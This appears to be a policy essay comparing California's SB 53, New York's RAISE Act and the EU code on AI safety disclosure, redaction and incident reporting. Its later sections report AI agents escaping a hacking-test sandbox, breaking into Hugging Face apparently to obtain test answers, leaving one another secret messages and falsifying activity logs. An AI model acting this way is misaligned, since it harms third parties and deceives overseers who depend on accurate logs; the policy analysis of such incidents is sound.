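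California's constitution required the legislature to explain why it was limiting public access to the reports. The legislature said they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention trade secrets, although the exemption will protect those as well. The exemption limits only what people can demand from the state, so a company can still publish its own incident report.

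New York also exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments, but the exemption seems to cite the wrong section. It refers to assessments under section 1421 of the act, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. A journalist could therefore argue that the exemption doesn't cover internal-use assessments. But a court would probably follow the legislature's evident intention, and the general exemptions for trade secrets and computer security could still apply.

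Both laws also restrict which government staff can read internal-use reports, though these limits don't cover incident reports. Cal OES must take all necessary precautions to limit access to staff "with a specific need to know the information". New York's office must take all reasonable precautions to limit it to staff "authorized to know" it. California's test seems stricter, because each official needs a particular reason to read a report, whereas a supervisor in New York could authorise a whole team.

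Here a legislature has applied "need to know", a rule for classified documents, to reports about commercial products. By restricting who may see the information, this part of the law moves towards classification, but not far. Neither statute requires a security clearance or creates a criminal penalty for officials who disclose the information, and either legislature could repeal its rule next year.

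### When one government body may tell another

In California, the attorney general or Cal OES may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* interprets this as a direction to be mindful of those risks, which seems right. An official who has weighed them can still send the report. But the statute lists only the risks of sharing a report, so a cautious official has a reason to withhold it.

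New York's office may consider the same risks "at its discretion", so it may also disregard them. The act lists suggested factors for deciding whether to share, including how severe an incident was and whether the danger continues. The office must also consider sending reports to the state's attorney general.

The states differ most over internal-use summaries. New York's office can share these with other government bodies. California's provision on sharing does not mention them, so SB 53 does not expressly let Cal OES share them, even with the legislature. If a summary described a dangerous unreleased model, the few people with a need to know might have to work out for themselves whom they could tell.

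Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York make wide use of its freedom to share confidential reports with other states, using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. Narayan points out that AI companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so the reports could give other states an early warning. Any report that New York's office shares is exempt from New York's public-records law, but another state's copy would be subject to that state's law. A company might therefore fear that its report would be only as secret as the state with the weakest confidentiality protections kept it.

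The public gets anonymised annual reports. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. New York's first report is due a year later. None of these reports may contain information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

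Anonymity will be hard because so few companies train frontier models. If Cal OES reviews only one incident in a year, almost any detail could identify the company, so the report may have to omit nearly everything except that an incident occurred. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to publish anything about internal-use summaries, not even the number it received. New York's office can include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe in general terms what the summaries show.

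### One passage, three sets of rules

Suppose that Tarn revises its framework when it releases Heron on 1 June 2027, and adds this passage:

> Tarn will not release a model if novices who use it complete more than 40% of the steps in our pathogen-growing test. Novices using Heron completed 37%. Any transfer of more than 2 gigabytes of Heron's weights in an hour alerts the security team.

The alarm setting is the easiest to redact in California and New York. A thief who knew it could copy the weights slowly enough to avoid setting off the alarm, so removing the figure is necessary for cybersecurity. Removing the whole sentence is probably unnecessary, because a thief gains little from learning that Tarn has an alarm. The published sentence might read "Any transfer of more than [figure removed: a thief could use it to avoid detection] of Heron's weights in an hour alerts the security team."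 Tarn would keep the unredacted version for five years.

Tarn would struggle to justify removing the threshold. The 40% figure would not help anyone grow a pathogen, and a rival would learn little of commercial value from it. Outsiders also need it to judge whether Tarn is keeping its promise.

A company would be most tempted to redact the test result. Tarn could argue that publishing how close Heron came to the threshold would attract people who want to misuse it. But nobody could learn how to misuse Heron from that number, and an attorney general might suspect that Tarn really wanted to avoid embarrassment. If Tarn removed the figure but left a sentence reporting that Heron had passed, it could also face a claim that the remaining text was misleading. The acts do not settle whether a permitted redaction protects a company from such a claim.

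| Item | Tarn's website, under the state laws | EU public summary, if Tarn publishes one | AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold (40%) | Should remain | Tarn can probably leave it out | Sees the figure |
| Test result (37%) | Hard to justify removing | A high-level description is enough | Sees the figure, the scoring method and sample answers |
| Alarm setting (2 gigabytes an hour) | Tarn can remove the figure with a note | Tarn can leave it out without a note | Sees the figure |

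Tarn must give the AI Office the full revised framework. Any independent experts the Commission appoints to evaluate Heron could also see the passage, under the same duty of confidentiality. Cal OES and New York's office would see only the version on the website, unless New York made a rule requiring the full text. California officials would need the attorney general to open an investigation to learn the alarm setting, even though Tarn is based in San Francisco and officials in Brussels would already know it.

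Tarn could keep the figure secret more easily by writing from the start only that it "monitors large transfers of model weights". It would then have nothing to redact, so it would not have to publish a note about a redaction, and the redaction clause would not require it to keep a fuller version. California requires only a description of how a company approaches the security of its weights, and that sentence might be acceptable as part of the description. New York requires detail, so a vague sentence is riskier there. In Europe, the Model Report must describe all of Tarn's security measures, and the AI Office can ask for more if the description is too thin.

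## The case that required publication limits secrecy

Supporters of these laws accept that companies will still withhold a lot. They argue that a duty to publish nevertheless limits secrecy, because a company that publishes by choice can stop when publishing becomes awkward.

The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, set out the initial argument, and Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, developed the argument. These sources are not independent. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the first and helped write the second, has since joined Anthropic, which backed the bill. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a pro-market think tank, comes from a different political direction and called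 mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Trusting companies and checking them

"Trust but verify" starts from the fact that developers know more about their models than anyone else does, so the state lets them design their own precautions. Bommasani and colleagues thought policy for checking these precautions should often prioritize public disclosure, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice a harm and governments have few staff to look for one.

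Supporters of required publication drew on the history of tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming accurately while the company called such projections speculative. Lawsuits eventually brought the tobacco research to light, but the main settlement came in 1998, more than forty years after strong evidence had linked smoking to lung cancer.

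The tobacco comparison supports the view that a company with private knowledge of a danger can have commercial reasons to hide it, and that a court may force it to disclose the danger too late. Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI companies of having the same motives as tobacco companies. The tobacco case also limits their argument, because the companies kept misleading people after independent evidence was available. The report therefore concluded that transparency was insufficient without independent verification.

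Advocates of disclosure answered the trade secrets objection by arguing that AI companies disclosed so little that they could disclose more with almost no competitive harm or extra work. Rivals already knew some of the information, and companies already produced much of it for their own use.

### Why a company might stop publishing

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener called the large AI companies' commitments admirable but warned that voluntary promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". A year later, *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (Anthropic, 2025) warned that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The warning is more credible because Anthropic was describing pressure on companies like itself. But Anthropic already published a safety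 policy and detailed system cards, so it also stood to gain from a law that made its rivals do the same.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, reported that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years. This only partly supports the argument, because a company can weaken a promise and still publish the weaker version in full.

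### When every company has to publish

If competition leads companies to disclose less, requiring all of them to publish should help. Senator Scott Wiener and Anthropic both wrote of a "level playing field", and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes the same point.

Suppose Tarn, the invented company that released Heron, has one rival, Vell. Each must decide whether to publish the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. A company that publishes alone loses customers, because its bad results make headlines and its rival's do not. If both publish, customers can compare them and come to trust the whole industry more. The table shows invented yearly profits for each company, in millions of dollars.

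| | Vell publishes | Vell stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tarn publishes | Tarn 80, Vell 80 | Tarn 30, Vell 100 |
| Tarn stays silent | Tarn 100, Vell 30 | Tarn 50, Vell 50 |

If Vell publishes, Tarn earns $100 million by staying silent and $80 million by publishing. If Vell stays silent, Tarn earns $50 million by staying silent and $30 million by publishing. Either way, Tarn earns $20 million more by staying silent. Vell faces the same choice, so both stay silent and earn $50 million each. This is a collective-action problem, because each would have earned $80 million if both had published.

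A law can solve the problem if it makes silence cost more than $20 million. If silence cost $25 million, a silent company would earn $75 million instead of $100 million when its rival published, and $25 million instead of $50 million when its rival didn't. Publishing would then pay better in both cases, so both companies would publish and earn $80 million each.

On these numbers, California's fines, capped at $1 million per violation, would not be enough. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The rest of the deterrent would have to come from bad publicity, the lawsuit itself or a company's reluctance to be seen breaking the law.

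The companies gain from the law only if publishing hurts a company mainly because its rival stays silent. Suppose instead that bad test results put customers off AI altogether, so that each company earns $40 million when both publish, and a company that stays silent while its rival publishes earns $60 million. The same $25 million cost for staying silent would still make both publish, but each would earn $10 million less than if both had stayed silent. They would want the law repealed, and until then they would publish as little as it allowed.

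The companies' behaviour doesn't show which version is closer to the truth. Anthropic backed SB 53, but the committee's analysis listed two industry groups against it and three more that would oppose it unless it was amended. OpenAI also opposed the bill. In June 2026, however, it published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), would write the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. OpenAI may have decided that it could accept disclosure if its rivals had to disclose too, and it may also have wanted to end state regulation.

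The law must also cover every serious competitor, because a rival below the $500 million revenue threshold could stay silent and take customers from both Tarn and Vell.

*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies a different limit. It attributes weakening safety policies to a coordination problem, not to a lack of transparency. Tarn and Vell could both publish everything and still cut their testing short to release first. Bommasani and colleagues expected disclosure combined with outside verification to help here as well, by starting a "race to the top" in which outsiders could spot any company that fell behind. But legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before it passed. The table therefore supports a claim about openness, but a law that made companies more open might not make them more careful.

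### From a promise to a duty

Suppose Tarn keeps its 40% limit on the pathogen-growing test but releases its next model despite a score of 44%. When frameworks were voluntary, Tarn would mainly have risked criticism, but under SB 53 the attorney general can sue.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that the law holds companies to their own commitments. But it objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection is strongest for promises about what happens inside the company, such as who can copy the model's weights. A promise about a test score is easier to check because Tarn must also summarise the result in its transparency report, and anyone can compare the result with the promise if the summary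 gives the figure.

Tarn could avoid breaking the promise by raising the limit to 50% before the release. SB 53 allows that but requires Tarn to publish a justification. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law ensured companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improved or competition grew.

The ban on misleading statements seems to cover the justification too. If Tarn raised the limit because Vell was about to release a better model, it would risk violating the ban by writing that new research had shown the old limit to be too cautious. But it could give the real reason, because the act does not require a good justification. Tarn can therefore still relax its safety limit, but it has to do so publicly. In Europe, the AI Office might be the only outsider to notice the change.

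### Evidence for later rules

Legislators who regulate AI early may write rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence they may act too late. Bommasani and colleagues, borrowing a term from an international scientific report, called this the "evidence dilemma". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, since the law makes companies produce evidence that can shape the next set of rules. If five companies publish their precautions against theft of model weights, for instance, a legislator can see which precautions are common enough to require of everyone.

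This idea appeals to people who disagree about how much regulation should follow. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) described the act's transparency measures as "evidence-generating". In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, preferred the act to SB 1047 because it left room for experiments while giving the state data on risks as they emerged.

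Little suggests so far that the evidence has changed policy. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported California's November proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies. These look like the stricter second stage that supporters had in mind. But they came after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and California might well have made them without reading any of the frameworks.

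Legislators may also never see some of the most useful evidence. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their assessments of risk from internal use. Companies now send Cal OES only confidential summaries of those assessments.

### Whether companies will promise less

The most direct objection is that companies will make vaguer promises once those promises bind them. When frameworks were voluntary, Tarn could announce a 40% limit at little risk, because it could drop the limit later. Now that breaking the promise can lead to a lawsuit, Tarn's lawyers might prefer to promise only that senior staff will consider the result. If other companies did the same, the public could learn less about their plans than it did before the law.

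SB 53 sets no minimum standards, which leaves room for companies to write the rules that bind them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write those rules.

Anthropic's response to the law shows another way to limit legal exposure. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document describing what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. An attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also meets the act's broad definition of a framework. If that argument failed, Anthropic could drop a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy without publishing a justification. But the public can still read both documents, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers both.

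Supporters can reply that a company that makes vague promises still has its other duties. Tarn must summarise its risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a new frontier model, however loosely it words its framework, and it must not mislead readers in the summary. A vague framework is also public, so researchers can compare it with Tarn's older version or with a more precise one from Vell. They may not get an explanation for the difference, though, because a company that replaced a precise voluntary framework with a vague one before SB 53 took effect did not have to justify the change.

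Legislators can also demand more detail. New York's act will do so from January 2027, and Anthropic wanted California to require companies to disclose more about their tests and precautions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces as it implements the law, though requiring more detail would probably take a new act.

The reply works better for test results than for promises. Tarn cannot escape the duty to report its test results by softening its framework, although it could run fewer tests. But the attorney general can enforce a promise only if it is definite enough to break, and neither state requires companies to make promises that definite. Only a comparison of frameworks from before and after 1 January 2026 can show whether companies' promises have become vaguer.

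## The case that the laws leave most secrecy in place

Some critics think these laws would be too weak even if every company wrote a precise framework. Companies would still choose their own danger thresholds, publish only summaries of their tests, and report only incidents that meet a very high bar. Their best evidence is from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

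### What a company can leave out

Because SB 53 sets no minimum standards, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. That probably goes too far, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risk, and an announcement of that kind contains no protocols. But very thin protocols might do. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that a company could "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. (Johnston was accusing OpenAI of failing to do even that.)

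A stronger complaint from the group is that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. The company only has to do what its framework promised. It may not have to tell the public either, because a discovery six months after release does not trigger a new transparency report. Newsom, who signed the bill, said it "does a little, not enough".

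Summaries also leave out how a test was run. Suppose Tarn's system card gives Heron's score on the pathogen-growing test as 37%, against a limit of 40%. A reader cannot tell how many novices took part, how long they had, or whether Heron's safeguards were switched on. If Tarn gave six people an afternoon each, the same model might well have scored 50% in a more generous test. The reported score is true and Tarn has kept its promise, but an outside scientist cannot judge how much protection that promise provides.

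### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, developed a more systematic version of this criticism. Their subject was training data, and in particular California's training-data law and the summary of training content that the EU requires. They did not examine safety frameworks. One of the group is Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California Report, so the criticism does not come from opponents of disclosure. They identify three fallacies, each of which is a gap that policymakers tend to overlook:

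- The specification gap lies between a law's aim and the disclosures it requires. A developer may have to state whether its training data included personal information, but that won't tell a particular person whether the developer used theirs.
- The enforcement gap lies between what companies must disclose on paper and what anyone does to make sure they disclose it accurately. Nobody can work out from a model's answers whether people consented to the use of their data, so a false statement may come to light only if a data worker or supplier complains.
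- The impact gap lies between disclosure and its results. A company can publish everything a law requires without changing how it builds models or helping the public to understand them.

The two gaps apply unevenly to safety frameworks. The specification gap clearly applies, since SB 53 aims to inform the public about catastrophic risk but requires only a company's summary of its own assessment. The enforcement gap is smaller for some claims and just as large for others. Once Tarn has released Heron, outside researchers can run a similar test and compare scores, which nobody can do with an undisclosed dataset. But they cannot check what Tarn writes about its own use of Heron.

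The impact gap seems less serious here. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that most people find mandatory disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful, and ordinary chatbot users are unlikely to read the developer's safety framework. But a framework can have an effect if a few dozen researchers, journalists and legislative staff read it closely, and SB 53 requires the company to comply with the framework it publishes. Shen and colleagues want disclosure laws to be effective "rather than merely symbolic", which is a reason to improve SB 53, not repeal it.

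### Which incidents a company must report

Incident reports are supposed to reveal what frameworks and summaries miss. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same words, as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
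3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The bar for reporting stolen weights is high. If a foreign intelligence service copied the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report it as a weight theft until someone was hurt.

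In California, a developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. From January 2027, New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) will require a report within 72 hours of when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by putting off its conclusion. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

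A developer's incident report can be short. The form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but SB 53 requires the agency to review developers' reports, not the public's. Few outsiders would know about an incident inside a company.

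The EU code covers much more. The law firm BCLP lists a two-day deadline for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. A company has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, notes that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The reports must also include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, neither of which is on California's list.

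The table applies these rules to some invented incidents at Tarn.

| Incident | California and New York | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thieves copy Heron's weights, and nobody gets hurt | No report | 5 days |
| Heron escapes Tarn's control and permanently disables a city's water system, doing $200 million of damage but injuring nobody | No report, unless Heron also deceived Tarn in the way the fourth definition describes | 2 days |
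| A user dies after following Heron's medical advice | Probably no report, because Tarn did not lose control of Heron | 10 days |
| Heron escapes Tarn's control and seriously injures one person | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 15 days |

European officials should therefore hear about many incidents that American officials will not. The public gains little directly from these extra reports, because the AI Office has to keep what it learns confidential.

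### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The test used agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack.

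On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. That is clearly right under most parts of the law's definition.

The incident does not fit the stolen-weights category. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials and found no evidence of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Even if the agents had taken a frontier model's weights, the category would not apply, because no one reported an injury.

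The attack comes closer to fitting the category for catastrophic risks that materialise. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of conduct, including unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. But it also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A lawyer could argue that any harm resulting from such a risk counts, because the category refers only to "harm" and does not repeat those figures. The more natural reading is that a risk of disaster materialises only when the disaster happens, and nobody reported losses on that scale.

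As for loss of control, OpenAI certainly lost control of its agents, but without a death or an injury the event does not count.

The deception category, by contrast, does not require an injury. Mission Local reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring.

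SB 53 excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer. That is narrower than KQED's reading, which was that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. It could argue that getting round controls is part of what a hacking test elicits, but the agents were supposed to attack the targets in the test, not OpenAI's own monitoring.

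The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had worked together to break into a real company without anyone asking them to, which seems to make a billion-dollar cyberattack more likely. OpenAI could answer that the damage was limited, and that the behavior of models with their filters off is weak evidence of the danger from models with their filters on. The statute does not specify the baseline for the increase or how large it must be. Snow's conclusion therefore holds for three of the four categories, but a court could reasonably disagree about deception.

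A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the state did not mean SB 53 to cover all security breaches at AI companies. That is a fair description of the law, but the Hugging Face attack was not a routine breach. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the state's law uses the same definition. The EU code would probably have required a report within five days, since it covers cyberattacks and OpenAI has signed it. A company might dispute, however, whether the code applies to a test inside an American laboratory.

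The critics' complaint about secrecy rests on more than the definition. Even if OpenAI had filed a report with Cal OES, the public would have had to wait until 2027 for an anonymised annual report.

### How the public found out

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure |
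| Later in July | OpenAI | Its own models had carried out the attack |
| Days later | Anthropic and Meta | Their models had broken out in similar ways |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research | How the agents had communicated and behaved |
| Early September | Reuters | OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

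None of these disclosures came through SB 53. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help, and its first notice did not name OpenAI as the source. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack only to an unidentified agent system. OpenAI says it learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the agents had chosen a victim with weaker defences, discovery might have taken much longer.

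According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI and third parties have since identified similar attacks by OpenAI's agents on targets other than Hugging Face, including foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

SB 53 does not ensure that a foreign government would learn of such an attack. If nobody was hurt and the damage fell short of a catastrophe, the developer would have to report the attack only if it met the deception test, and the report would go to officials in California. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to tell an organisation whose systems one of their models has broken into.

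The most detailed independent account of the Hugging Face attack also depended on OpenAI's consent to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The two groups looked at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report is therefore useful for understanding what the agents did, but it does not establish what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand.

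Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53 on 21 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the law to apply to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would fit the Hugging Face attack. But if the reports still went to Cal OES in confidence, officials would learn more without the public necessarily doing so.

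Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has a point, because the bill would have required developers to report a critical failure of their controls, or a model acting on its own initiative, even if no one was hurt. But the event would have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that too.

Supporters of SB 53 concede some of this. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November that California would need to make sure enough information on serious incidents reached the government. Newsom's spokesperson replied to critics that the state had designed the law to be updated. Wiener told KQED that he still considered it a strong law but did not think the work was finished. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear "if anyone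 is actually complying with SB 53".

### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

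Bonta brought the case under two older laws. California's unfair-competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading the public. Public-nuisance law, usually used against hazards such as pollution, lets officials act against something that endangers a whole community. Neither requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under these laws, a court can also order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for breaches of its disclosure and reporting rules.

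Bonta's complaint does not list SB 53 on its title page or mention it in the opening paragraphs, where he bases his case on what OpenAI told the public. He alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. If those policies included the framework it published under SB 53, the same conduct would also breach SB 53, and Bonta could still bring that breach into the case because the unfair-competition law covers unlawful practices.

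No court has ruled on these allegations. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment on the suit, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* includes no reply. OpenAI had earlier given a different public account of the attack, saying that the models found a previously unknown flaw in its systems and that it needed better monitoring and stronger protections during tests. The two sides seem likely to dispute whether the attack was foreseeable. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable," arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment had weaknesses.

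A subpoena can also work slowly. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI responded to his office with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If he is right, the state's chief law officer still lacked a full list about seven weeks after serving the September subpoena. A court can order OpenAI to produce one, an important difference from classified records. But researchers and journalists have no comparable power, and the public learned of the figure of 80 losses of control only because Bonta put it in a lawsuit.

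The disclosure laws might have much of their effect indirectly, which gives their defenders some support. In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the New York State Legislature put the same clause in the RAISE Act. Once a company has publicly described how it contains its models, an attorney general can compare the description with what happened and sue for deception, even if the incident was too small to report under SB 53.

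The complaint supports part of that reply. Public statements about safety gave Bonta material for a suit under another law, and the suit covers an event that Cal OES considered outside SB 53's reporting rules. But the complaint's opening describes repeated assurances from OpenAI without tying them to any document that SB 53 required. OpenAI was making public statements about safety years before the law existed, so Bonta might have been able to bring much the same case without it. The evidence that the statements were misleading came from the attack and its aftermath, not from a framework or a transparency report.

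SB 53 could matter more in the next case. A cautious lawyer at another company might respond to this lawsuit by advising it to publish less about safety. Without a disclosure law, the company could follow that advice and leave an attorney general with nothing to compare with its conduct. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must still describe how it responds to critical safety incidents and manages the risks of internal use. However, its lawyers could make those descriptions too vague to be much use in court.

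## The case that forced publication goes too far

Some companies and trade groups think a government oversteps when it makes a developer publish anything of substance, because publication can destroy trade secrets, force a company to speak against its will, or help people who want to attack or copy its models. Others accept that developers should publish but want the federal government to make the rules, rather than California or New York.

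### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The property is usually land. A trade secret is different because its owner still has the information after the state publishes it, but the information loses most of its value to the owner. If California published an AI company's recipe for filtering training data, the company could still use the recipe, but so could its competitors.

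The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property protected by the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides before it could sell them. From 1972 to 1978, federal law promised to keep trade secrets confidential, so Monsanto could reasonably expect secrecy for data it submitted in those years, and disclosing that data could be a taking. Congress then changed the law to allow disclosure. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted afterwards, because it knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could seek payment but could not block the disclosure.

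Companies that object to forced publication can cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, and allowed itself to publish the lists if that might reduce health risks. The federal appeals court in Boston found this an unconstitutional taking. The state argued that the companies had accepted the terms by continuing to sell cigarettes there, but the judge who wrote the lead opinion answered that permission to sell a legal product was not much of a benefit in return. The judges who ruled for the companies did not all give the same reasons, which makes the case a weaker precedent.

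California falls under a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, which ruled against industry in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug makers to report costs and prices to the state, which may publish even trade secrets when it considers this to be in the public interest. The court reversed a ruling that this was a taking. The takings-law blog inversecondemnation points out that Oregon had not disclosed any trade secrets. PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' association, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning a manufacturer could never bring a takings claim over its secrets. If the losing side's reading is even roughly right, AI companies would have little chance of winning with this argument in California.

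xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tried it anyway. In December 2025 it sued over AB 2013, the Californian law that makes developers post a summary of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains the reasoning: unusual, high-quality data gives a model its competitive edge, and developers spend heavily to find it.

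In the latest ruling, on 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the lawsuit continued. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, he accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret but found that xAI had argued in generalities. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it had conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". The day after it sued, xAI had posted a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that full compliance would require more. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, had already noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted general summaries without apparent difficulty.

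Companies have much less to object to in SB 53 than in AB 2013, because SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets and AB 2013 has no such exception. Sokhansanj calls this a "safety valve" against takings claims, and it may prevent nearly all of them. If a passage in Tarn's framework is a trade secret, Tarn can remove it and the state takes nothing. If a court decides that it isn't one, Tarn must publish it but has no property to lose. The two sides could still disagree about how much of the text Tarn needed to remove.

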